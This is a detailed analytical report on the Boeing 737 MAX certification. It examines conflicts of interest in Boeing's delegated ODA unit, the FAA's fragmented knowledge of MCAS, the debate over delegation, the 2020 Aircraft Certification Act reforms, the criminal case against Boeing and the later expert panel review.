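Unit members had a dual loyalty because they owed the FAA honest findings and owed Boeing the work it paid for, and the two could want different things. Managers who set a project's deadline could also influence the appraisals, promotions and workloads of the unit members whose findings the project needed.

Suppose a simulator test produces one awkward result among several good ones, and the engineers think the pilot was having a bad day. A unit member can accept this explanation or ask for more tests. More tests will take weeks, and the member's manager will have to explain the delay to someone more senior, and will remember it. Accepting the explanation will please everyone in the building, while asking for more tests will need a good argument, so a member who is honestly unsure may accept it without being told to. Each such decision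 can be defended, but over hundreds of them, the doubtful cases will tend to be decided against more testing.

Workload has a similar effect, because a member with too much to check has to rely more on summaries written by the engineers who want approval. Working among colleagues for years also has this effect. If everyone in a company assumes that pilots will react within a few seconds, a member who shares the assumption will not feel pressed to accept it. That member would truthfully answer "no" to a survey question about pressure, so a survey could miss much of the problem.

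The committees' evidence fits parts of this account. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award in September 2016 for their role in developing the MAX's Level B training, and gave Teal stock options when the aircraft completed its first flight. A former employee told Bloomberg that Boeing's performance reviews focused on cost savings, not safety. None of these rewards was for a unit member's findings, but unit members worked for the company that gave them.

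The clearest example of one person with two conflicting jobs comes from another manufacturer, GE Aviation. Richard Kucera, an engineer there, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to prepare engines for tests and also run those tests on the FAA's behalf. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". His job description created the conflict even without an improper order.

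Schedule and cost pressure could influence individual decisions even though Boeing as a whole had a far greater interest in a safe aircraft than in a quick one. The crashes and the grounding cost the company more than $20 billion, about fifty times the most it might have owed Southwest. For the people making each decision, though, a delay was certain and would come soon, and a particular person would be blamed for it. A crash seemed very unlikely, and if one happened, it would probably be years later and hard to trace to a single finding.

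### Hindsight and other explanations

Muilenburg accepted that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day, but said it never took priority over safety. When Boeing released messages in which employees complained about the MAX simulators, it acknowledged their "provocative language" but said the simulators worked properly and the messages dated from early in the simulators' service.

Some of the most vivid evidence of pressure concerns the factory rather than the design. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were leading people to bypass procedures, and recommended stopping the line. Boeing kept increasing production. This reflects badly on its priorities, but the FAA had approved the design 15 months before his warning, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence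 that the problems he identified contributed to either crash.

Hindsight affects the rest of the evidence. Investigators who know that MCAS brought down two aircraft will search for emails about MCAS and find the engineers who turned out to be right. A programme of this size must have produced many other worries that came to nothing, and some that Boeing fixed. It is hard to judge how unreasonable the dismissals looked at the time without knowing how many there were. The engineer who argued for synthetic airspeed wrote in 2020 that a manager told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The remark is damning if accurate, but he reported it five years later, after both crashes.

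Boeing might have misjudged MCAS even without schedule and cost pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's own guidance on how fast pilots recognise and respond to failures needed updating, so Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly was not purely a product of the sales campaign. Pressure probably explains why Boeing was so reluctant to test the assumption. The company did not recommend simulator training for all MAX pilots until January 2020. The New York Times reported that in recent simulator tests, pilots had not used the right procedures for emergencies.

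## What did the FAA know, and was delegation to blame?

Between 2012 and 2017 Boeing told several parts of the FAA about MCAS, but each received only some of the information, and nobody at the agency put it together until after the Lion Air crash. Much of the evidence comes from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which published a timeline of the certification on 29 June 2020 without making recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). In February 2021 it published an audit with 14 recommendations.

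Three groups at the FAA needed to understand MCAS. Engineers in the Boeing oversight office judged whether the design met the rules, and the agency's test pilots flew the aircraft. The Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle handled the training and manuals that airline pilots would need.

### What Boeing told each group

Boeing mentioned MCAS in meetings during 2012 and 2013 but did not stress it, according to the Inspector General's timeline (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing presented the software as a change to the existing speed trim system that would rarely activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). This description was mostly fair at the time, because the first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet, and could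 move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. But Boeing did not tell the FAA that its test pilot had taken ten seconds to react in the 2012 simulator test.

For a while the FAA planned to do its own check of MCAS. On 14 April 2015 it let Boeing's unit approve several documents in the certification plan for the elevator and stabilizer, but it kept approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS.

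At 8:00 a.m. on 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a fundamental redesign of MCAS that let it act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. At 11:16 a.m., Mark Forkner, by then Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing argued that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which was roughly true of the previous version but not of the redesign.

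The FAA official who received the email agreed to the request without knowing about the redesign. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote, or whether anyone had coordinated it with his request. After that request, the FAA made its provisional decision on training, and in January 2017 Forkner asked it to delete MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the MAX and the NG for pilots. The officials who had approved his first request did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

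The FAA's test pilots knew more. Boeing planned for them to try the new version of MCAS in an engineering simulator around 13 June 2016 and in the air around 11 July. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the pilots who flew the MAX that summer were aware of the change. Boeing has relied on this in its defence, and says it also told the FAA and foreign regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds. But pilots who see MCAS work normally with a good sensor learn little about what it will do with a faulty one.

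The Inspector General found that the test pilots' knowledge of the change had not reached the key certification engineers or the people responsible for pilot training, and that Boeing had submitted no documents describing the change. Asked whose job it was to tell the FAA, Teal said that "the certification plans would have to be updated". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had updated those plans, or the preliminary safety assessment, to describe how MCAS worked at low speed.

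In November 2016 Boeing sent the FAA the stabilizer safety analysis, which the agency had kept for its own review. In December the FAA accepted it and delegated the final approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a draft of a second safety analysis, for the flight control computer that runs MCAS, because some information needed correcting. At the same time, it delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing, two months before it certified the aircraft. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that FAA managers saw nothing unusual in a manufacturer submitting its safety assessments so late. Even if that is true, the FAA's last chance to examine MCAS closely came when a delay would have cost Boeing the most.

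FAA engineers first asked Boeing detailed questions about MCAS at meetings in early January 2019, about 20 months after the MAX began carrying passengers. Some of them got their first full explanation of how the system worked at those meetings.

Boeing denies hiding anything. In September 2020 one of its lawyers wrote to the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, by name and as a "new" system. The committee's staff largely accept this, and say that Boeing "did not hide MCAS from regulators". They object to how Boeing described the system, following the 2013 plan to play down how new it was. Both sides can be right, because the FAA heard the name for years without learning what the system could do.

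### Why the oversight office did not catch the error

An engineer in the FAA's Boeing oversight office who wanted to understand MCAS would have had to work from two certification plans, one for the elevator and stabilizer and one for the autopilot and flight control computers, and even those might not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents Boeing submitted would not have shown FAA staff which signals MCAS used, how it was built or how much control it had. The FAA reviewed the file after the Lion Air crash and decided that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment.

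The FAA uses issue papers to flag unusual features and work through the problems with the manufacturer. It wrote 88 for the MAX, including four on flight controls, but none on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS should have qualified as novel because it moved the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, whereas pilots and earlier systems had used the stabilizer to trim the aircraft.

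The name MCAS may have helped to obscure the danger of the MAX's system, because Boeing had already used it for a system on a US Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. A pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. Anyone at the FAA who pictured that version would have had little reason to worry about the MAX's.

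The office was also short of experienced people. Those it had might not have investigated further because, according to the Inspector General's second report, engineers there worked in "an organizational culture driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the FAA admitted it had communicated poorly, both with Boeing and internally.

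FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee about a dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cable would survive if an engine broke apart. Managers sided with Boeing against the recommendation of 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

The other case concerned the 787, whose wings contain a lot of carbon fibre, which conducts electricity poorly. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a lightning strike, but then built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The Boeing oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said there was nothing wrong with building the wings first, since Boeing could not deliver them without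 approval. One FAA official thought Boeing was gaming the system, because managers would be reluctant to make it scrap finished wings.

Neither case can explain MCAS directly, because the office's engineers did not know enough about MCAS to object to it. Managers may have had good technical reasons for some reversals, although the staff say those 18 officials never received a persuasive rebuttal. The cases matter more for what other engineers learn from them. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 34% cited fear of retribution as one reason people don't report them.

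### Between the two crashes

The FAA's most important decision about the MAX after October 2018 was to let it keep flying, and the agency did not delegate that decision. Its emergency directive of 7 November warned that the aircraft could pitch down too far, lose a lot of altitude and possibly hit the ground, according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The directive pointed crews to existing procedures but, like the bulletin Boeing had issued the day before, did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information.

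The FAA also estimated that the aircraft would have about 15 accidents over the life of the fleet, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). That would be one every two or three years if the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years. The House committee's staff titled their discussion of the estimate "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

One can see how officials could know this figure and still not ground the aircraft, since they did not intend to leave MCAS as it was for decades. Boeing was working towards new software by 12 April 2019, under the FAA's supervision, and the directive was supposed to protect passengers until then. At one accident every two or three years, the chance of another in five months would be about one in seven to one in five. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance would have been lower, because airlines had only part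 of the planned fleet and pilots now had a procedure.

But that is still an enormous risk to accept for an airliner, and there was reason to doubt the assumptions. The MAX had crashed after only 17 months of service with a small fleet, which suggested that the real rate might be much higher than estimated. The directive also relied on pilots recognising the fault and responding in time. Boeing had assumed the same when it assessed MCAS, and the Lion Air pilots had not managed it. The Inspector General later found weaknesses in how the FAA assesses risk after an accident, and HSToday reported that the agency might not consistently follow the most effective process.

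The FAA continued to question Boeing over the winter, and on 13 December 2018 the chair of the board that sets 737 training wrote to the company. Boeing replied on 30 January, three months after the first crash, that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals were still valid and that the differences MCAS made did not affect flight safety. The deputy head of Boeing's ODA unit, which is supposed to represent the FAA, sent the reply.

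By 8 February the Boeing oversight office had drafted its own report on MCAS. It found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances", or breaches of the rules. The draft was still with managers when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed on 10 March. They never finished it, and told the Inspector General that it had been "overtaken by events".

### The argument over delegation

The House committee's staff blame delegation, at least as the FAA practised it. They found that excessive delegation had eroded the agency's ability to oversee Boeing, and they call the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". They also describe the FAA as a captured regulator, meaning one that serves the industry it is supposed to police. Of the FAA staff who answered the draft survey, 43% thought the agency delegated too many certification activities. The FAA's unions had warned about the conflict of interest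 before the crashes.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review defended delegation in principle, but its defence assumed adequate oversight, which the reviewers did not think Boeing had received. Their chairman also wrote in the covering letter that the recommendations do not address whether the ODA system is desirable.

The Special Committee defended the system more fully. But it delivered its report on 16 January 2020, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), five months before the Inspector General's timeline and more than a year before the audit. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation panel, had the Inspector General's timeline when they said, in a statement published by AJOT, that the FAA had followed its certification process, relying on assumptions that it and Boeing must now re-evaluate.

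The two parties on the committee disagreed more about what the events meant than about what had happened. The Democratic staff also reported that the FAA had found no noncompliances, and took this as proof that the process was broken. The Inspector General took a position between theirs, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that its limits had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Delegation is only one part of that process, so this finding does not settle whether delegation was to blame.

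### Would the FAA have rated MCAS differently?

One way to judge whether delegation was to blame is to imagine that the FAA had made every finding on MCAS itself, with its engineers working from the same documents and assumptions as Boeing's unit. Aviation regulators rate a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as major, which made sense only if pilots corrected the problem quickly.

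FAA engineers would probably have accepted that rating. FAA guidance itself assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The safety assessment Boeing submitted omitted key assumptions about pilots' reactions, so a reviewer would have struggled to see how much depended on them. The FAA also had the stabilizer analysis in November 2016 and accepted it before delegating the approval.

The FAA's conduct after the Lion Air crash supports the same conclusion. By February 2019 its engineers knew far more about MCAS than they had in 2016, yet they still found no broken rule. The draft report is not quite a fair test, since the oversight office was reviewing a certification it had supervised and had some interest in finding that everyone had followed the rules. But the FAA itself decided to keep the fleet flying because it assumed, much as Boeing had, that pilots would cope.

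The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA staff had been fully aware of how MCAS worked, they would have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. This is the best evidence that closer FAA involvement would have helped. It is an opinion about what people would have done, but the specialists who gave it had spent two weeks studying Boeing's compliance documents.

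The case for blaming delegation therefore depends on whether FAA engineers would have kept studying the documents they had. An engineer who must personally sign a finding has a reason to ask what happens if the sensor fails, and might have asked Boeing for its simulator results. If those results had shown that a slow response could be catastrophic, the engineer would have wanted to know how many pilots would respond that slowly. Delegation made it less likely that anyone at the FAA would ask these questions. Keeping the finding at the FAA would not have guaranteed that someone asked, especially in an office with so few experienced engineers and an aircraft due for approval within months.

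The later recertification is a poor guide to what the FAA would have done in 2016, because it came after two crashes and under worldwide scrutiny. The agency made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them, and it found much more to fix. It also required Boeing to submit a document, missing from the 2016 file, showing how its changes affected the speed trim system and the safety of the aircraft. Keeping the work at the FAA still did not exclude Boeing, since the Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that the company had inappropriately influenced the agency's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

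### Four causes

The record contains at least four causes that critics often group together as delegation: withheld information, outdated rules, thin oversight and conflict of interest. The evidence for each is different, and only conflict of interest necessarily involves people who work for the company and the regulator at the same time.

The evidence that Boeing withheld information is strong. Boeing cited the ten-second simulator result in internal documents from July 2015 but never gave it to the FAA. It also submitted no documents on the 2016 redesign and let the training group rely on an out-of-date description. A company can do all this whenever the regulator depends on it for facts, whether or not its own staff also make the findings. It is harder to say how much was deliberate, and the House staff wrote that it was difficult to know whether the omissions were intentionally deceptive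 or just poor judgement.

Outdated rules explain why so little of this broke a regulation. Boeing had no specific duty to share the ten-second result or its employees' doubts about MCAS. The FAA left it to the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule for derivative aircraft worked well enough for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects or how pilots would deal with those effects. The FAA and Boeing had followed that rule correctly. The House Democrats' staff, the Republican leaders, the foreign regulators and the Inspector General agree that something in the rules or the assumptions behind them had to change. They disagree about much else, so they are unlikely to share a reason to get this wrong.

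The FAA's thin oversight is also well documented, and it explains why the agency did not discover what Boeing had not volunteered. Besides its staffing problem, the FAA began in 2015 to favour counselling and training over penalties for companies that broke the rules. The Government Accountability Office found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019. The FAA had meant to punish companies less, so the fall does not prove that they behaved worse, but the agency had not determined whether the new policy was achieving its goals. In 2021 the Inspector General found that the FAA still had no risk-based way of overseeing Boeing's unit, ten years after first asking for better risk assessment.

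There is plenty of evidence of conflict of interest as a general problem, but less that ties it to the rating of MCAS. The House staff's detailed findings go further than their summary on what unit members knew. A unit member agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. Four unit members knew about the ten-second result, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. A unit member asked about the single sensor in 2015. The staff also attribute the 2016 concerns to unit members, although their timeline attributes one to an engineer and the other to an adviser to the unit. Another unit member knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work, and did not inform the FAA.

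The staff accept that not all of this broke the FAA's rules or guidance. Even so, it counts against the view that better information would have been enough, because unit members had facts that the FAA lacked and the aircraft still went into service with a single sensor. Their loyalty to Boeing may be the reason. They may also have believed, like their colleagues, that pilots would react quickly, in which case an independent reviewer with the same training could have made the same mistake.

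The evidence of pressure is more general. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 29% of the unit members who replied were worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. The Inspector General cited documented cases in which Boeing managers had pushed for a finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review". In November 2018, just after the Lion Air crash but for unrelated reasons, the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on unit members. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA did not accept the reply. None of this evidence shows a manager telling a unit member how to rate MCAS.

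## What did the reforms change?

The FAA cleared a redesigned MAX to fly again in November 2020. On 27 December Congress enacted the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), which changed how the FAA delegates certification work. Eleven days later, prosecutors settled a fraud charge with Boeing. Most of the Act's provisions address something that went wrong on the MAX, although the FAA took years to carry out several of them.

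### The new MCAS

With the new software, MCAS would probably never have acted on the Lion Air flight, because the aircraft's two sensors disagreed by far more than the limit at which the flight control computers now switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alert the crew. The original design was safe only if pilots recognised a fault and corrected it within seconds. Their reaction time now matters much less, because MCAS can push the nose down only once per event and pilots can still hold it up.

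The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots, which Boeing had promised airlines they would not need. It made Boeing fix the alert for disagreeing sensors, revise emergency checklists and separate some of the stabilizer's control wiring, because a short circuit there might have moved the stabilizer. Boeing and the FAA found the wiring problem, which played no part in either crash, because they were re-examining the whole stabilizer system as well as MCAS.

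### Foreign regulators make their own checks

Before the crashes, other aviation authorities usually approved an American airliner after a limited check of their own and relied on the FAA for the rest. In 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told the FAA that it would instead approve the changes to the MAX itself. It reviewed flight controls well beyond MCAS, flew the aircraft with its own test pilots, and let the MAX return on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Canada also ran its own review and flight tests, and lifted its ban a week before the Europeans. The United Kingdom had left the European system at the start of that month, so its decision was legally separate, though British regulators had followed the European review closely.

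These authorities accepted the FAA's version of MCAS but disagreed with the FAA on other points. Canada and the European agency allowed crews to pull a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, if it activated falsely. It had done so on the captain's side on both accident flights. The European agency also barred the MAX from some high-precision approaches at first, and got Boeing to agree to develop another source of angle-of-attack data.

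Foreign regulators' separate reviews made only a modest difference to the aircraft, but they changed Boeing's position more, since the company could no longer assume that persuading the FAA would be enough. These regulators still rely on the FAA for much of the detail, because otherwise every country would have to repeat every test.

### Who may join the unit

Boeing had chosen its unit members with little FAA involvement. Since 1 January 2022, a company that designs aircraft or engines has needed the FAA's approval for each new member. The FAA has 30 days to decide on each candidate, who must meet minimum qualifications for technical skill, knowledge of the rules and "good moral character". It can withdraw its approval at any time and may not delegate the approval decision to the company. Congress also told the FAA to review existing unit members at airliner manufacturers, because the approval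 rule for new members would not have covered those who had worked on the MAX.

This gives the FAA a veto over candidates, but the company still proposes them, and then pays and promotes those who are approved. An official reading an application can check a candidate's experience, but can hardly tell whether that person will stand up to a manager two years later. The FAA can withdraw approval from a member who gives in too easily, but this power does not protect a member who has annoyed the company by refusing to give in.

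Congress tried to help such members by giving them closer contact with the agency. The FAA must now assign advisers to makers of large airliners and their engines. These advisers talk regularly with the unit members who make findings, and monitor those members' work. This restores something like the contact that individual designees had before the ODA. In October 2021, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency told its teams for Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric to assign advisers within 60 days. The page says they advise each company's oversight office, but under the Act they advise the members themselves. The advisers' value must depend on how many there are, because a few dozen engineers cannot know 1,500 people well.

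Boeing's guidelines had also restricted when a unit member could contact FAA engineers. Under the Act, neither the company nor the FAA may stop a member from seeking advice from FAA staff. A company can still recommend that members ask colleagues first, but its manual must make clear that they may go straight to the FAA.

### The ban on interference

Supervisors at airliner manufacturers now break the law if they interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and they can be personally fined for it. Congress defined interference partly as "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence the member improperly. This high bar would not cover a manager who shows annoyance at every delay but never threatens anyone.

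The definition also covers other duties that conflict with a member's work for the FAA, whatever the employer's intent in assigning them. This part is more useful because the unit members Boeing surveyed in 2016 had complained more about heavy workloads and confused roles than about threats. It also seems to cover the GE Aviation engineer who had to prepare engines for tests and then run the tests for the FAA.

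In the FAA's *N 8100.17* (2022), the agency applied the rules to every company with an ODA. It then replaced this notice each year with a slightly revised one. By the time of the FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024), the procedure worked as follows:

1. Once a year, the company asks every unit member, anonymously, about interference that nobody has reported.
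2. When someone does report interference, the company tells the FAA within two business days and normally finishes investigating within 30 days.
3. The FAA team that oversees the company decides whether to accept the result.
4. A separate FAA group, the Interference Review Team, checks that decision before the company hears it.

The last step guards against an FAA office that has grown too close to the company it supervises. The second step is weaker because the company investigates its own managers. Members can complain directly to the FAA, but the agency may then ask the company to investigate the complaint.

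The 2024 notice also dropped the requirement for a full investigation whenever the anonymous survey pointed to unreported interference, which the FAA called an error in the earlier versions. A company now only has to evaluate the answers. The change is defensible because an anonymous complaint may give an investigator little to go on. But an internal survey revealed the undue pressure at Boeing, and a company could again collect results like those without having to investigate them in full.

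The FAA moved this policy from temporary notices to its permanent instructions in October 2025, with its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). A month earlier, it had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence, as Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports. Unit staff must also now take recurrent ethics training, a requirement that Congress added in a 2024 law and the FAA began to carry out with a one-year notice in March 2026.

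### What manufacturers must disclose

The new disclosure rules cover systems like MCAS. The FAA must require airliner manufacturers to submit the details and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, regardless of what it has delegated. Congress also required them to disclose any handling quality that meets the regulations only with the help of software, and any failure that the company expects or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic.

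Under the reforms, Boeing would have had to explain MCAS fully, but it is less clear whether it would have had to hand over its 2012 simulator test. The test pilot called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not conclude that the failure itself should be rated catastrophic. A company could still argue that one bad session did not reflect its overall assessment.

Other disclosure rules address how the FAA lost track of MCAS. A manufacturer must report any change that would materially alter what it has already submitted, and the FAA must set milestones for reassessing whether a system has become novel. Had these rules applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the redesign when it made MCAS more powerful. Applicants for an amended type certificate must also list all new and changed systems in a single document at the start. The FAA must ensure that pilots' manuals describe any system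 like MCAS and what to do when it fails, so an official could no longer agree to leave one out.

A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine alone would not deter a large manufacturer, since Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million for each MAX if its pilots needed more training. It may also be hard to impose, because even the House staff could not tell whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate. The penalty for individuals could be a stronger deterrent, because a pilot who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf loses the licence needed to captain an airliner.

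### What the FAA must check before delegating

The FAA may no longer delegate any finding on a critical feature of an airliner until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. The rule addresses the belief, which Boeing and the FAA had both accepted, that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted MCAS command. The FAA can still delegate routine tasks without this step.

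The definition of a critical feature has a gap. It covers features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, but Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS command as major, one level lower, because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. An FAA engineer who accepted that rating might therefore see no need to check the assumption. Congress partly closed the gap by telling the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times, to examine the data behind them, and to ensure that any change rated major or worse gets an appropriate review.

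Congress also reversed some of its own earlier policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate. The Act deleted two provisions from 2018 that had pushed the agency to delegate more fully, and left it with a plainer duty to inspect the work and act on the findings.

The reforms made the commercial promise behind many of Boeing's decisions illegal. Until the FAA has decided how much training a new airliner needs, the manufacturer may not offer customers rebates that depend on that decision. It also may not make any commitment about training unless it clearly warns the buyer that the FAA has yet to decide.

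### Inside the companies and the FAA

Congress also required any company that both designs and builds aircraft to have a safety management system, an organised way of finding hazards, deciding how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. The system must include confidential reporting for employees, with a summary sent to the FAA at least twice a year. Manufacturers must also collect experience from airlines and pilots to test whether the original design assumptions were right. Boeing's engineers had raised concerns about MCAS that never left the company. A summary might have shown the FAA that such concerns existed, though a short line in one is easy to miss.

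Congress ordered an independent panel to assess whether companies with an ODA for airliners could be trusted with it. Its 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, other manufacturers and elsewhere. The panel could decide by majority vote to enter a company's premises, read its unredacted records and interview its staff. It could publish a recommendation only if 18 members endorsed it, so recommendations too hostile or too friendly to industry were unlikely to pass. The panel reviewed Boeing and made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to the company alone, and the FAA accepted all of them.

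Several provisions concern the FAA's own staff. Employees may not receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines, a response to the schedule pressure that the Inspector General had described in the Boeing oversight office. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour, so anyone directly involved in a certification decision can now appeal it, and the senior official who decides the appeal must give written reasons. During an appeal, senior officials must disclose any private conversation about it with the manufacturer. FAA staff also have a confidential way to report safety concerns.

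Nobody at the FAA had pieced together a full understanding of MCAS on the MAX. The Act requires a team of specialists from different fields to advise on each new airliner, and the FAA must answer the team's recommendations in writing. In February 2022 the agency went further and extended its independent review boards to smaller aircraft and drones. It has also set up a permanent office to oversee the ODA programme. Congress authorised spending $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff, but the money has to come from a separate budget vote.

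### Late and unfinished

The FAA promptly made some of the changes that needed only an internal instruction, but it was late with most of those that needed a formal rule.

| Measure | Deadline in the Act | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of new unit members | 1 January 2022 | Ordered it in October 2021 |
| Expert panel on ODA companies | January 2021 | Appointed the panel in January 2023 |
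| Rule on safety assessments | December 2022 | Adopted the rule in August 2024 |
| Rule on safety management systems | About January 2023 | Adopted the rule in April 2024 |
| New rule on derivative aircraft | December 2023 | Listed no such rule in November 2024 |

The missing rule on derivative aircraft is probably the most important gap. Congress told the FAA to work out when a change is too large for an amended type certificate, and gave the example of software that keeps an aircraft stable when earlier versions did not need it. Under a strict version of that rule, Boeing might have had to apply for a new type certificate for the MAX, at much greater cost. The rule still appears to be unfinished in 2026, though the FAA's list of reforms is not always current. It still called the safety-assessment rule a proposal three months after the agency had adopted it.

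The requirement to use realistic pilot response times also depends on further FAA action. The Act bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has tested its assumptions about pilots, but only after the FAA issues certain regulations on pilot response. The agency's 2024 list includes guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path but no such regulations.

Congress relaxed one of its own reforms. From December 2022, the FAA was not supposed to certify an airliner without a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, which the 737 lacks. That month Congress exempted the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, which the FAA had not yet approved. In return, Boeing had to add improved angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings, much as the European and Canadian regulators had wanted.

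### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what Boeing's technical pilots had told the FAA group responsible for training, and did not depend on whether the design broke any rule. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue it if Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion and complied with the agreement for three years. Of that total, $243.6 million was a criminal fine, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families.

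Nobody has gone to prison over the MAX. Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict does not contradict Boeing's own admissions, because a conviction required the jury to be sure that he meant to defraud someone.

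In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. After the change of administration, the Justice Department negotiated a different deal in May 2025 and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, made up of a second fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million (about two fifths of the total) for its own compliance, safety and quality programmes.

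Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in Boeing's acquittal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), and the Forkner verdict gave them some reason to worry. Dozens of families fought the deal, while Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 others supported it. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed the law left him no choice, though he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public."

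On 31 March 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the criminal case against Boeing. In May it declined to rehear the families' appeals, holding that it had no jurisdiction to review the decision (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

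## Have the reforms worked?

The criminal case ended without a trial, so no court examined whether Boeing had changed. The best evidence comes from the expert panel that Congress ordered and from what happened on Boeing's production lines while the FAA carried out the reforms. This evidence shows more about what Boeing and the FAA set up than about whether those changes work.

### What the expert panel found

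The panel first met in March 2023, and its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, dated 26 February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member. The panel also analysed seven surveys, but it did not choose the questions because Boeing and two of its unions had run the surveys.

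The report is mostly qualitative and rarely gives the number of interviewees who held a view, so it has no figure to compare with the 39% of unit members who reported undue pressure in 2016. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made people more guarded. If so, the criticisms the panel heard deserve a little more weight.

Boeing had restructured its ODA unit in 2021, separating its administration from the design engineers and business units. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, because managers could still affect a unit member's salary and place in the furlough ranking, the order in which the company would send staff home without pay. Some unit members said in interviews that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers had begun to treat them differently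 or had given them new assignments they had not asked for. A member would struggle to prove that either was "blatant or egregious" interference under the 2020 Act.

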